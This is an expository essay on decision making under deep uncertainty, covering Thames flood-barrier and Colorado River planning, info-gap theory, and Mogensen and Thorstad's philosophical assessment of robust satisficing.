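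To keep its options open, the agency needs rights to the land for every possible design of a future barrier until it chooses one. It has to secure this land by 2050, in an area where land is in great demand. Critics also doubt that there is time to wait. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a press article, one critic, Cloke, points out that it took 31 years after the flood of 1953 to build the existing barrier. The agency replies in the same article that it uses the higher sea-level scenario from the official 2018 projections and will reappraise its options ahead of the 2030 review. That scenario allows for a rise of up to 1.15 metres by 2100, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

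In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain would have to build the new Thames barrier 20 years earlier than planned because of climate change, according to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). The Environment Agency's published date is still 2070, and it allows 30 years between the decision and a working barrier. If London needs the barrier by 2050, the same lead time would have required a decision in 2020.

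### Water planning on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies seven American states that have long disagreed about how to share it. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describe how the states used RDM to find strategies that would make the basin less vulnerable. The fuller RAND report, *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), covers 23,508 futures, which combine 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs.

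Scenario discovery identified a few conditions under which the system tended to fail. Lake Mead, the main reservoir for the lower states, tended to drop below the critical level of 1,000 feet when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. The upper states tended to miss their required deliveries only in drier futures, when the long-term average was below 13.8 million and the driest eight years averaged less than 11.2 million. Since 15 million is close to the river's average over the past century, Lake Mead could fall below the critical level without a dramatic change in the climate. After the study, the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the states set up working groups on urban conservation, farm water and river flows.

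A basin-wide result can hide large differences between users. Under Colorado's rules, holders of older water rights take their share first, so the same drought may ruin one farm but not its neighbour. Antonia Hadjimichael ran the state's water allocation model through hundreds of thousands of futures and found that the main cause of shortage differed between users, and even between mild and severe shortages for the same user. No single robustness measure captured all of these effects. Her abstract appears in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty for Planning Water Systems Adaptation* (2026), a conference session of the European Geosciences Union.

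Another abstract in the session gives a rare inside view of the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which has used DMDU analysis since 2010. The district supplies 19 million people, partly from the Colorado River. Its board made climate adaptation its central focus in 2023, and the district is now preparing a master plan. Henry Graumlich, who has taken part in its planning for more than fifteen years, calls the process messy. He suspects that the district's institutions, which developed around its old water supply, no longer suit the supply it will have. A stress test of the district's plans would not reveal that problem unless it included the institutions among the uncertainties.

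### Info-gap theory

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best guess and asks how wrong it can be before a plan's result drops below a required level:

robustness of plan q = the largest α such that R(q, u) ≥ r for every future u in U(α)

Here R(q, u) is the result of plan q in future u, r is the required level, and U(α) contains all the futures within distance α of the best guess. Suppose the best guess is that the sea will rise 6 mm a year, and a wall has to be high enough for 50 years. A wall built for a rise of 0.6 metres can cope with 12 mm a year, which is 100 percent above the guess, so α is 1. A wall built for 0.9 metres can cope with 18 mm a year, which is 200 percent above the guess, so α is 2 and the taller wall is more robust. The analyst needs no probabilities, but the score depends on the best guess. Some critics also regard the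 method as an old decision rule under a new name.

Kwakkel and Haasnoot review studies that compared several of these methods on the same problems. Two teams found that info-gap theory and RDM led to similar but not identical results. Another found that info-gap theory and robust optimization produced substantially different plans. A city's plan could therefore depend on which method its analyst uses. These papers usually recommend combining methods, but that doesn't settle which plan the city should build.

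### Do the methods lead to better decisions?

The most direct comparison with the orthodox approach is a simulation in Lempert and Collins's *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007), which used a simple lake-pollution model much like the one in Bartholomew and Kwakkel's comparison. It tested expected utility maximization and the precautionary principle against three versions of robustness: giving up some of the best possible performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing well enough over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from. This is a fairly modest claim from an inventor of RDM, and it rests on a single small model.

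Experiments with people test whether the tools change what users choose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. Some used a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and others used a version that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

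So the presentation affects the choice. Calling this an improvement assumes that the robust strategy was the better one. A defender of expected value could conclude from the same result that the scenarios made people too cautious.

Neither kind of study can show that a method works over the decades its plans are meant to cover. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND wrote in 1993, in a passage that Haasnoot and colleagues quote, that "nothing done in the short term" can prove that a planning method works. Watching one plan over time would not prove it either, unless a competing plan ran in parallel. London's adaptive flood plan, for example, cannbe compared with a fixed plan running in the same city at the same time. The difficulty is greatest for decisions whose effects may last for hundreds or thousands of years, which are the ones that interest Mogensen and Thorstad.

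Haasnoot and colleagues reply that other design sciences also draw on practical experience, theory and tests in virtual worlds. A simulation can supply the parallel plans that Dewar wanted, thousands if necessary. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since a method that kept failing in simulations would be hard to recommend. But the analysts also build the virtual worlds, so the test can have the same gaps as the plan. Haasnoot and colleagues' own Dutch case mainly showed that the method was workable and that policymakers were interested in it.

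Outside a few well-funded fields, the methods are still not widely used. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 28 resources and 16 tools. Together the tools cover every core part of the process, but they have persistent trouble with large problems. Most of the guidance is introductory and tends to focus on water, and there is much less detailed technical help with particular methods. Schlumberger and colleagues think this scattered material partly explains the limited uptake.

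AI policy is one of the newer fields where people have proposed using adaptive plans. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends RDM for the policies in which AI companies say how they will handle dangerous capabilities. These policies already have triggers, such as test results that require a company to add safeguards, but the triggers are mostly internal to each company. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, including the threshold at which each would act. The proposal has no results yet. An RDM analysis would still need a model of how AI could cause harm, a set of futures to run it in, and some agreement about what counts as failure.

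## Is robust satisficing a sound rule for long-term choices?

Robust satisficing means preferring the plan that gives a good enough result across the widest range of futures or probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad circulated their assessment of this rule as a working paper in 2020 and published it in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2022. They are sympathetic to the people who use the rule, but they don't reach a firm verdict on it.

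### Framing a decision and making it

RDM may not come with a rule at all. Lempert and three co-authors wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy", and that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to think about. The philosopher Casey Helgeson takes a similar view of DMDU research as a whole. He says it is mostly about how to set up a decision problem, whereas academic decision theory is mostly about how to choose once the problem is set up.

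But Lempert also wrote in 2002 that robustness and satisficing are "particularly appropriate for situations of deep uncertainty", and Mogensen and Thorstad take that as a claim about how people should choose. They doubt that anyone could fully separate framing from choosing, because an analyst needs some idea of a good decision to know which results to display. Lempert objected that RDM studies often compare several rules, so examining only one would be too narrow. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that the tools work with other rules, but think robust satisficing is distinctive enough to deserve scrutiny.

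Robust satisficing could be a standard that makes a choice right, or a practical procedure that tends to lead people to right choices. A procedure needs evidence that it works, and nobody has observed how these methods perform over the periods their plans cover. In the 2020 version of their paper, Mogensen and Thorstad wrote that "all we have to go on is whether it works in theory". They therefore mostly examine robust satisficing as a standard, though the published version allows for indirect evidence.

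### Rules that depend on one or two distributions

The case for robustness starts from an objection to Broome's advice, which bases the whole decision on one best-guess probability distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a similar objection applies to several rules for people who refuse to settle on one distribution. These rules use the whole set of admissible probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability function.

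Take the flood wall again, and suppose the evidence allows any probability from 3 to 12 percent for a two-metre rise. The one-metre wall then has an expected cost of between 2.9 and 5.6 billion dollars, while the two-metre wall always costs 5 billion. With only these two walls on offer, the rules give these results:

| Rule | What it permits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any option that is best under at least one admissible distribution | Either wall |
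| Maximal | Any option, unless a single rival beats it under every admissible distribution | Either wall |
| Conservative | Only an option that is best under every admissible distribution | Neither wall |
| MaxMinEU | The option with the best worst-case expected value | Two-metre wall |
| HurwiczEU | The option with the best weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values | Two-metre wall if the worst case gets more than about 78% of the weight |

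MaxMinEU picks the taller wall solely because of the 12 percent estimate, although the one-metre wall is cheaper over seven-ninths of the range. A single committee member can approve an option under the Liberal rule and block one under the Conservative rule. In the carbon study, Mogensen and Thorstad expect the Liberal rule to permit the tax, the subsidy or both together, and the Conservative rule to permit none of them.

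HurwiczEU uses two distributions instead of one, but it still leaves out the distributions between them. Suppose two tax policies do equally well when markets work perfectly and equally badly when they fail completely, but one of them does much better in between. HurwiczEU ranks the two equally, and a tiny advantage at either extreme could make it rank the worse one higher.

Rules of this kind also have a practical drawback. In *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) note that the standard rules can return many options, with no control over the number. They propose regret-based rules that return no more options than the decision maker has said they can handle. A shorter list is easier to use, but using regret to shorten it creates another difficulty, as the voting analogy below shows.

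### Does counting futures hide a probability?

The complaint that one or two distributions have too much power assumes that it makes sense to say a plan does badly under *more* admissible distributions than it does well under. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any measure of "more" will in effect be a probability.

The problem is easiest to see with futures. In the earlier example with plans A, B and C, A and C tied when success meant a regret of at most 20, with two futures each. But A succeeds in futures 1 and 2, and C in futures 2 and 3. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A has a 90 percent chance of success and C has 40 percent. In general:

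share of futures in which a plan succeeds = its probability of success, if all the futures are equally likely

In a 1972 paper that became a standard reference on robustness, the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that maximizing their robustness score was equivalent to maximizing expected value with equal probabilities, where every success is worth 1 and every failure 0.

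Counting distributions instead of futures might seem to avoid the difficulty. Starr, whose domain criterion Lempert has named as an inspiration for robust satisficing, thought that relying on one uniform distribution made a decision too sensitive to those particular numbers. He gave equal weight to every possible distribution instead. But the statistician Leonard Savage had an argument that such weights collapse into a single distribution:

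overall probability of an event = sum, over all distributions, of (weight of the distribution × probability it gives the event)

If a planner spreads weight evenly over every probability from 3 to 30 percent for the two-metre rise, the overall probability of that rise is 16.5 percent. The expected cost is then 6.95 billion for the one-metre wall and 5 billion for the two-metre wall, so the planner could have used ordinary expected value from the start.

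Mogensen and Thorstad supply the missing step in the argument that the planner must accept the average. If the planner learned that the evidence supported 8 percent, they should adopt 8 percent, and likewise for any other figure. A planner who would defer to the evidence in this way, but is unsure what it supports, must therefore adopt the weighted average. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Nils-Eric Sahlin replied to Savage that the spread of the weights can matter as well as the average. That may be right, but Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the planner still has a single probability for the event.

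A better reply is that the weights are not probabilities. Probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as the six faces of a die. The philosopher James Joyce holds that incomplete evidence can make it right to have an imprecise opinion, which is represented by the whole admissible set, with no single member being the correct one. Saying that a plan does well under 80 percent of the set would then describe a share of the set, like saying that 80 percent of a committee agrees.

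In a talk on the paper, Mogensen described himself and Thorstad as "interested if not wholly persuaded" by this reply. It has two limits. First, RDM authors often describe probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that a correct distribution exists but nobody knows which it is. Second, most RDM studies count futures rather than distributions, and exactly one future will come true, so the reply does not apply to them.

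Even if the weights are not probabilities, someone has to choose them. With equal weight on each percentage point from 3 to 30, the two-metre wall is cheaper over 74 percent of the range. But an analyst could just as well give equal weight to equal ratios, so that the range from 3 to 6 percent counts as much as that from 6 to 12. The one-metre wall is then cheaper over about 52 percent of the range, and the domain criterion picks it instead. A commenter in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* similarly objects that decisions would depend heavily on how people divide their uncertainty between the set and the distributions inside it. In a forum exchange under *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of the methods concedes that the worry about arbitrary scenarios is justified, but points to research on selecting scenarios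 more carefully.

RDM can avoid much of this trouble by not using the count to decide. Robalino and Lempert charted which probabilities would favour each climate policy and left readers to judge those probabilities. This requires no equal weights, but it gives up robust satisficing as a rule for choosing.

### Why settle for good enough?

A preference for robustness doesn't by itself explain the preference for "good enough". Starr's rule counts the distributions under which an option is *best*, so it is robust without being satisficing. (Applied researchers sometimes use the name differently. In *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024), "domain criterion" means the share of scenarios in which a plan meets a minimum standard.)

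RDM authors often cite the economist Herbert Simon, who made satisficing famous. His satisficer looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that meets a set standard, which saves the effort of searching further. Mogensen and Thorstad agree that RDM involves some searching, since people add new plans as they go, but they don't think Simon's reason supports satisficing in the final choice. By then the plans are side by side, and picking the better one takes no extra effort.

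The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing in that situation. In one of his examples, a dying man in a fairy tale gets a wish and asks for his family to be comfortably well off, although he could have asked for more and would have preferred it. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In policy, satisficing might permit a climate plan with satisfactory emissions and costs even when another plan would do better on both in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad respond by treating robust satisfactoriness as necessary for a good choice but not sufficient. Suppose a fourth plan yielded 65 in every future, while C yielded 60. Both would meet a threshold of 55, but the planner could reject C because the fourth plan always does better.

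### The analogy with voting

That answer removes a difficulty but gives no positive reason to satisfice. Mogensen and Thorstad look for one in voting theory, treating each admissible distribution as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each distribution votes for the option with the highest expected value, as in plurality voting, where people vote for one candidate. Under robust satisficing, each distribution votes for every option whose expected value is good enough. This resembles approval voting, where people may vote for as many candidates as they like.

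Suppose there are two voters, each holding one of the two sets of probabilities from the earlier example. Plans A, B and C have expected values of 78, 74 and 60 for the first voter, and 58, 68 and 60 for the second. Under plurality voting, A and B tie with one vote each. If anything above 65 is good enough, the first voter approves of A and B and the second approves only of B, so B wins.

Approval voting has an advantage when similar options compete. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 percent of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. If the combination is split into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly, each version gets 30 percent and the tax alone wins with 40, although nobody has changed their mind about taxes. Under approval voting, most people who accept one version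 would presumably accept the other, and the tax alone would lose.

This matters even more for policies than for politicians, because candidates can withdraw to avoid splitting the vote, while an analyst can divide any policy into as many versions as they like. The economist Amartya Sen formalized the requirement as condition α, under which an option that wins from a larger menu must also win from any smaller menu that includes it. The tax violates this condition because it wins against two combinations but loses against one.

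Approval voting meets the condition only if "good enough" doesn't depend on what else is available. Regret does depend on it. Add a plan D to the earlier table that pays nothing in the first two futures and 100 in the third. (Regret is in brackets.)

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Futures with regret of 20 or less | Futures with payoff of 55 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 60 (10) | 0 (100) | 2 | 2 |
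| B | 80 (20) | 70 (0) | 50 (50) | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60 (40) | 60 (10) | 60 (40) | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 (100) | 0 (70) | 100 (0) | 1 | 1 |

Without D, B wins on regret with three futures to A's two. Adding D puts A in a tie with B for first place, although neither plan has changed and hardly anyone would choose D. On the fixed threshold of 55, C wins with or without D. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold, which means rejecting the way RDM studies usually define success.

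Lempert, Popper and Bankes used regret because they thought decision makers want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". Mogensen and Thorstad give this aim less weight than protection against spoilers like D. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but people would still call the result a catastrophe.

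Their case is strong for catastrophes that some plan can prevent. It is weaker when there is a future in which every available plan misses the threshold. Under a fixed threshold, that future has no effect on the choice, even if one plan would save far more homes in it than another. A near miss also counts the same as a disaster. In the table, B has a payoff of 50 in future 3 and A has a payoff of 0, but both count as failures.

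Mogensen and Thorstad think the biggest obstacle to defending robust satisficing is that approval voting, even if it is better than plurality voting, may be worse than some other method that needs no threshold. Among the original three plans, if all possible distributions count equally, B has a higher expected value than A under 81 percent of them and a higher one than C under 83 percent. This makes B the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each rival in a head-to-head vote. But with a threshold of 55, approval voting chooses C, which is good enough under every distribution, over B, which is good enough under 96 percent. Raising the threshold to 65 makes B the winner, so the result depends on the choice of threshold.

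### A heuristic for institutions

Thorstad later took a different approach in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. He argues that DMDU methods are not rival standards of right choice. He sees them as heuristics, meaning practical shortcuts for making decisions, and identifies four features that they share with other heuristics:

| Feature | Example in DMDU |
|---|---|
| They ignore some relevant information | Analysts choose futures that bear on the policy question and leave out others |
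| They draw only some of the possible conclusions | Info-gap theory finds how wrong a guess can be before a plan fails, but not how badly it then fails |
| They mix searching with choosing | RDM uses the failures of one set of plans to design the next |
| They give advice on building the model | Analysts consult experts and stakeholders about which futures are plausible |

None of this would make sense in a standard of right choice, since information stays relevant even when somebody ignores it. Reading the rule as a shortcut also somewhat weakens the worry about hidden probabilities, because a shortcut can weight futures equally without implying that they are equally likely, as long as it works.

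The heuristic reading lets Thorstad answer people who ask why institutions don't just maximize expected utility. Even if the right choice is the one with the highest expected utility, it doesn't follow that people should calculate expected utility when they choose. Someone who calculated it for every kindness to their family would probably be a worse parent and a colder spouse. Similarly, an institution might get better results from RDM than from an elaborate probability model that it cannot afford or that fits sparse data too closely.

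Thorstad uses the same reading to answer the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, who argues that info-gap theory is just the old maximin rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Sniedovich has a point about the mathematics, because requiring an acceptable result in every future within some distance of the best guess is the same as requiring the worst of those results to be acceptable. Thorstad replies that the novelty is in the detailed guidance on building models, finding options and deciding when to stop. This seems right about RDM, but it doesn't show that maximin is a good rule for the final choice.

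The larger difficulty is that the evidence for DMDU methods is insufficient. Thorstad says that they often deliver good decisions at moderate cost, but the studies he cites for this are about the failures of traditional models. As he and Mogensen had already explained, such failures can't favour RDM over other methods, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Thorstad also suggests that institutions developed DMDU methods while facing the problems they are meant to solve, much as evolution shaped human shortcuts. But learning needs feedback, and an organization that plans for a century gets very little of it. DMDU methods can also overfit, as the lake-pollution comparison showed.

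### The debate among effective altruists

A similar argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of them are longtermists, who give high priority to improving the far future. In September 2020 a post there, *How to think about an uncertain future*, criticized longtermists for relying too much on expected value calculations and urged them to learn from DMDU. Like Thorstad, it accepted that maximizing true expected value might be the ideal and objected only to the calculations as a tool.

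The post drew on Thorstad and Mogensen (2020). *Heuristics for clueless agents* argues that people with no idea of the long-run effects of their choices can still have rational procedures for choosing. The post's author went further and concluded that cluelessness comes entirely from using the wrong decision procedure. That seems too quick, since changing the procedure doesn't reveal what the effects will be.

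Several commenters doubted that longtermists depended on such calculations, and one noted that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had explicitly argued against relying on them. Another commenter pointed out that robust planning can make some problems worse. For example, if a stranger threatens to cause infinite suffering unless you hand over your wallet, and you can't rule the threat out, the plan that avoids disaster in every future is to hand it over.

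Mogensen replied that the appeal of these methods to practitioners was a strong reason to take them seriously. He then raised two questions that he and Thorstad were working on: whether robustness tacitly relies on probabilities, and why it should lead to satisficing. The post's author accepted that every decision tool implies some probabilities, and said the point was to stop speculative estimates from causing large changes of plan. The author was unsure about satisficing, but suggested that it might work like the safety margin in a bridge, which protects against problems the engineers didn't foresee. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a similar idea in their paper without endorsing it. About a year after the post, a commenter asked for evidence that the tools had worked for the US military, and the author described the available evidence as "pretty weak".

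Another commenter sketched how someone might make a rigorous case. An analyst's simple model could be treated as a random draw from the many they might have built. Researchers could then test which decision rules, applied to these simple models, come closest to the best choice under the full model the analyst would build with unlimited time. Robust rules might do best because they depend less on the quirks of any one simple model. This would at least make Thorstad's claim testable. But a further reply questioned whether unlimited time would lead to a single correct model, and if Joyce is right about imprecise opinions, it might not.
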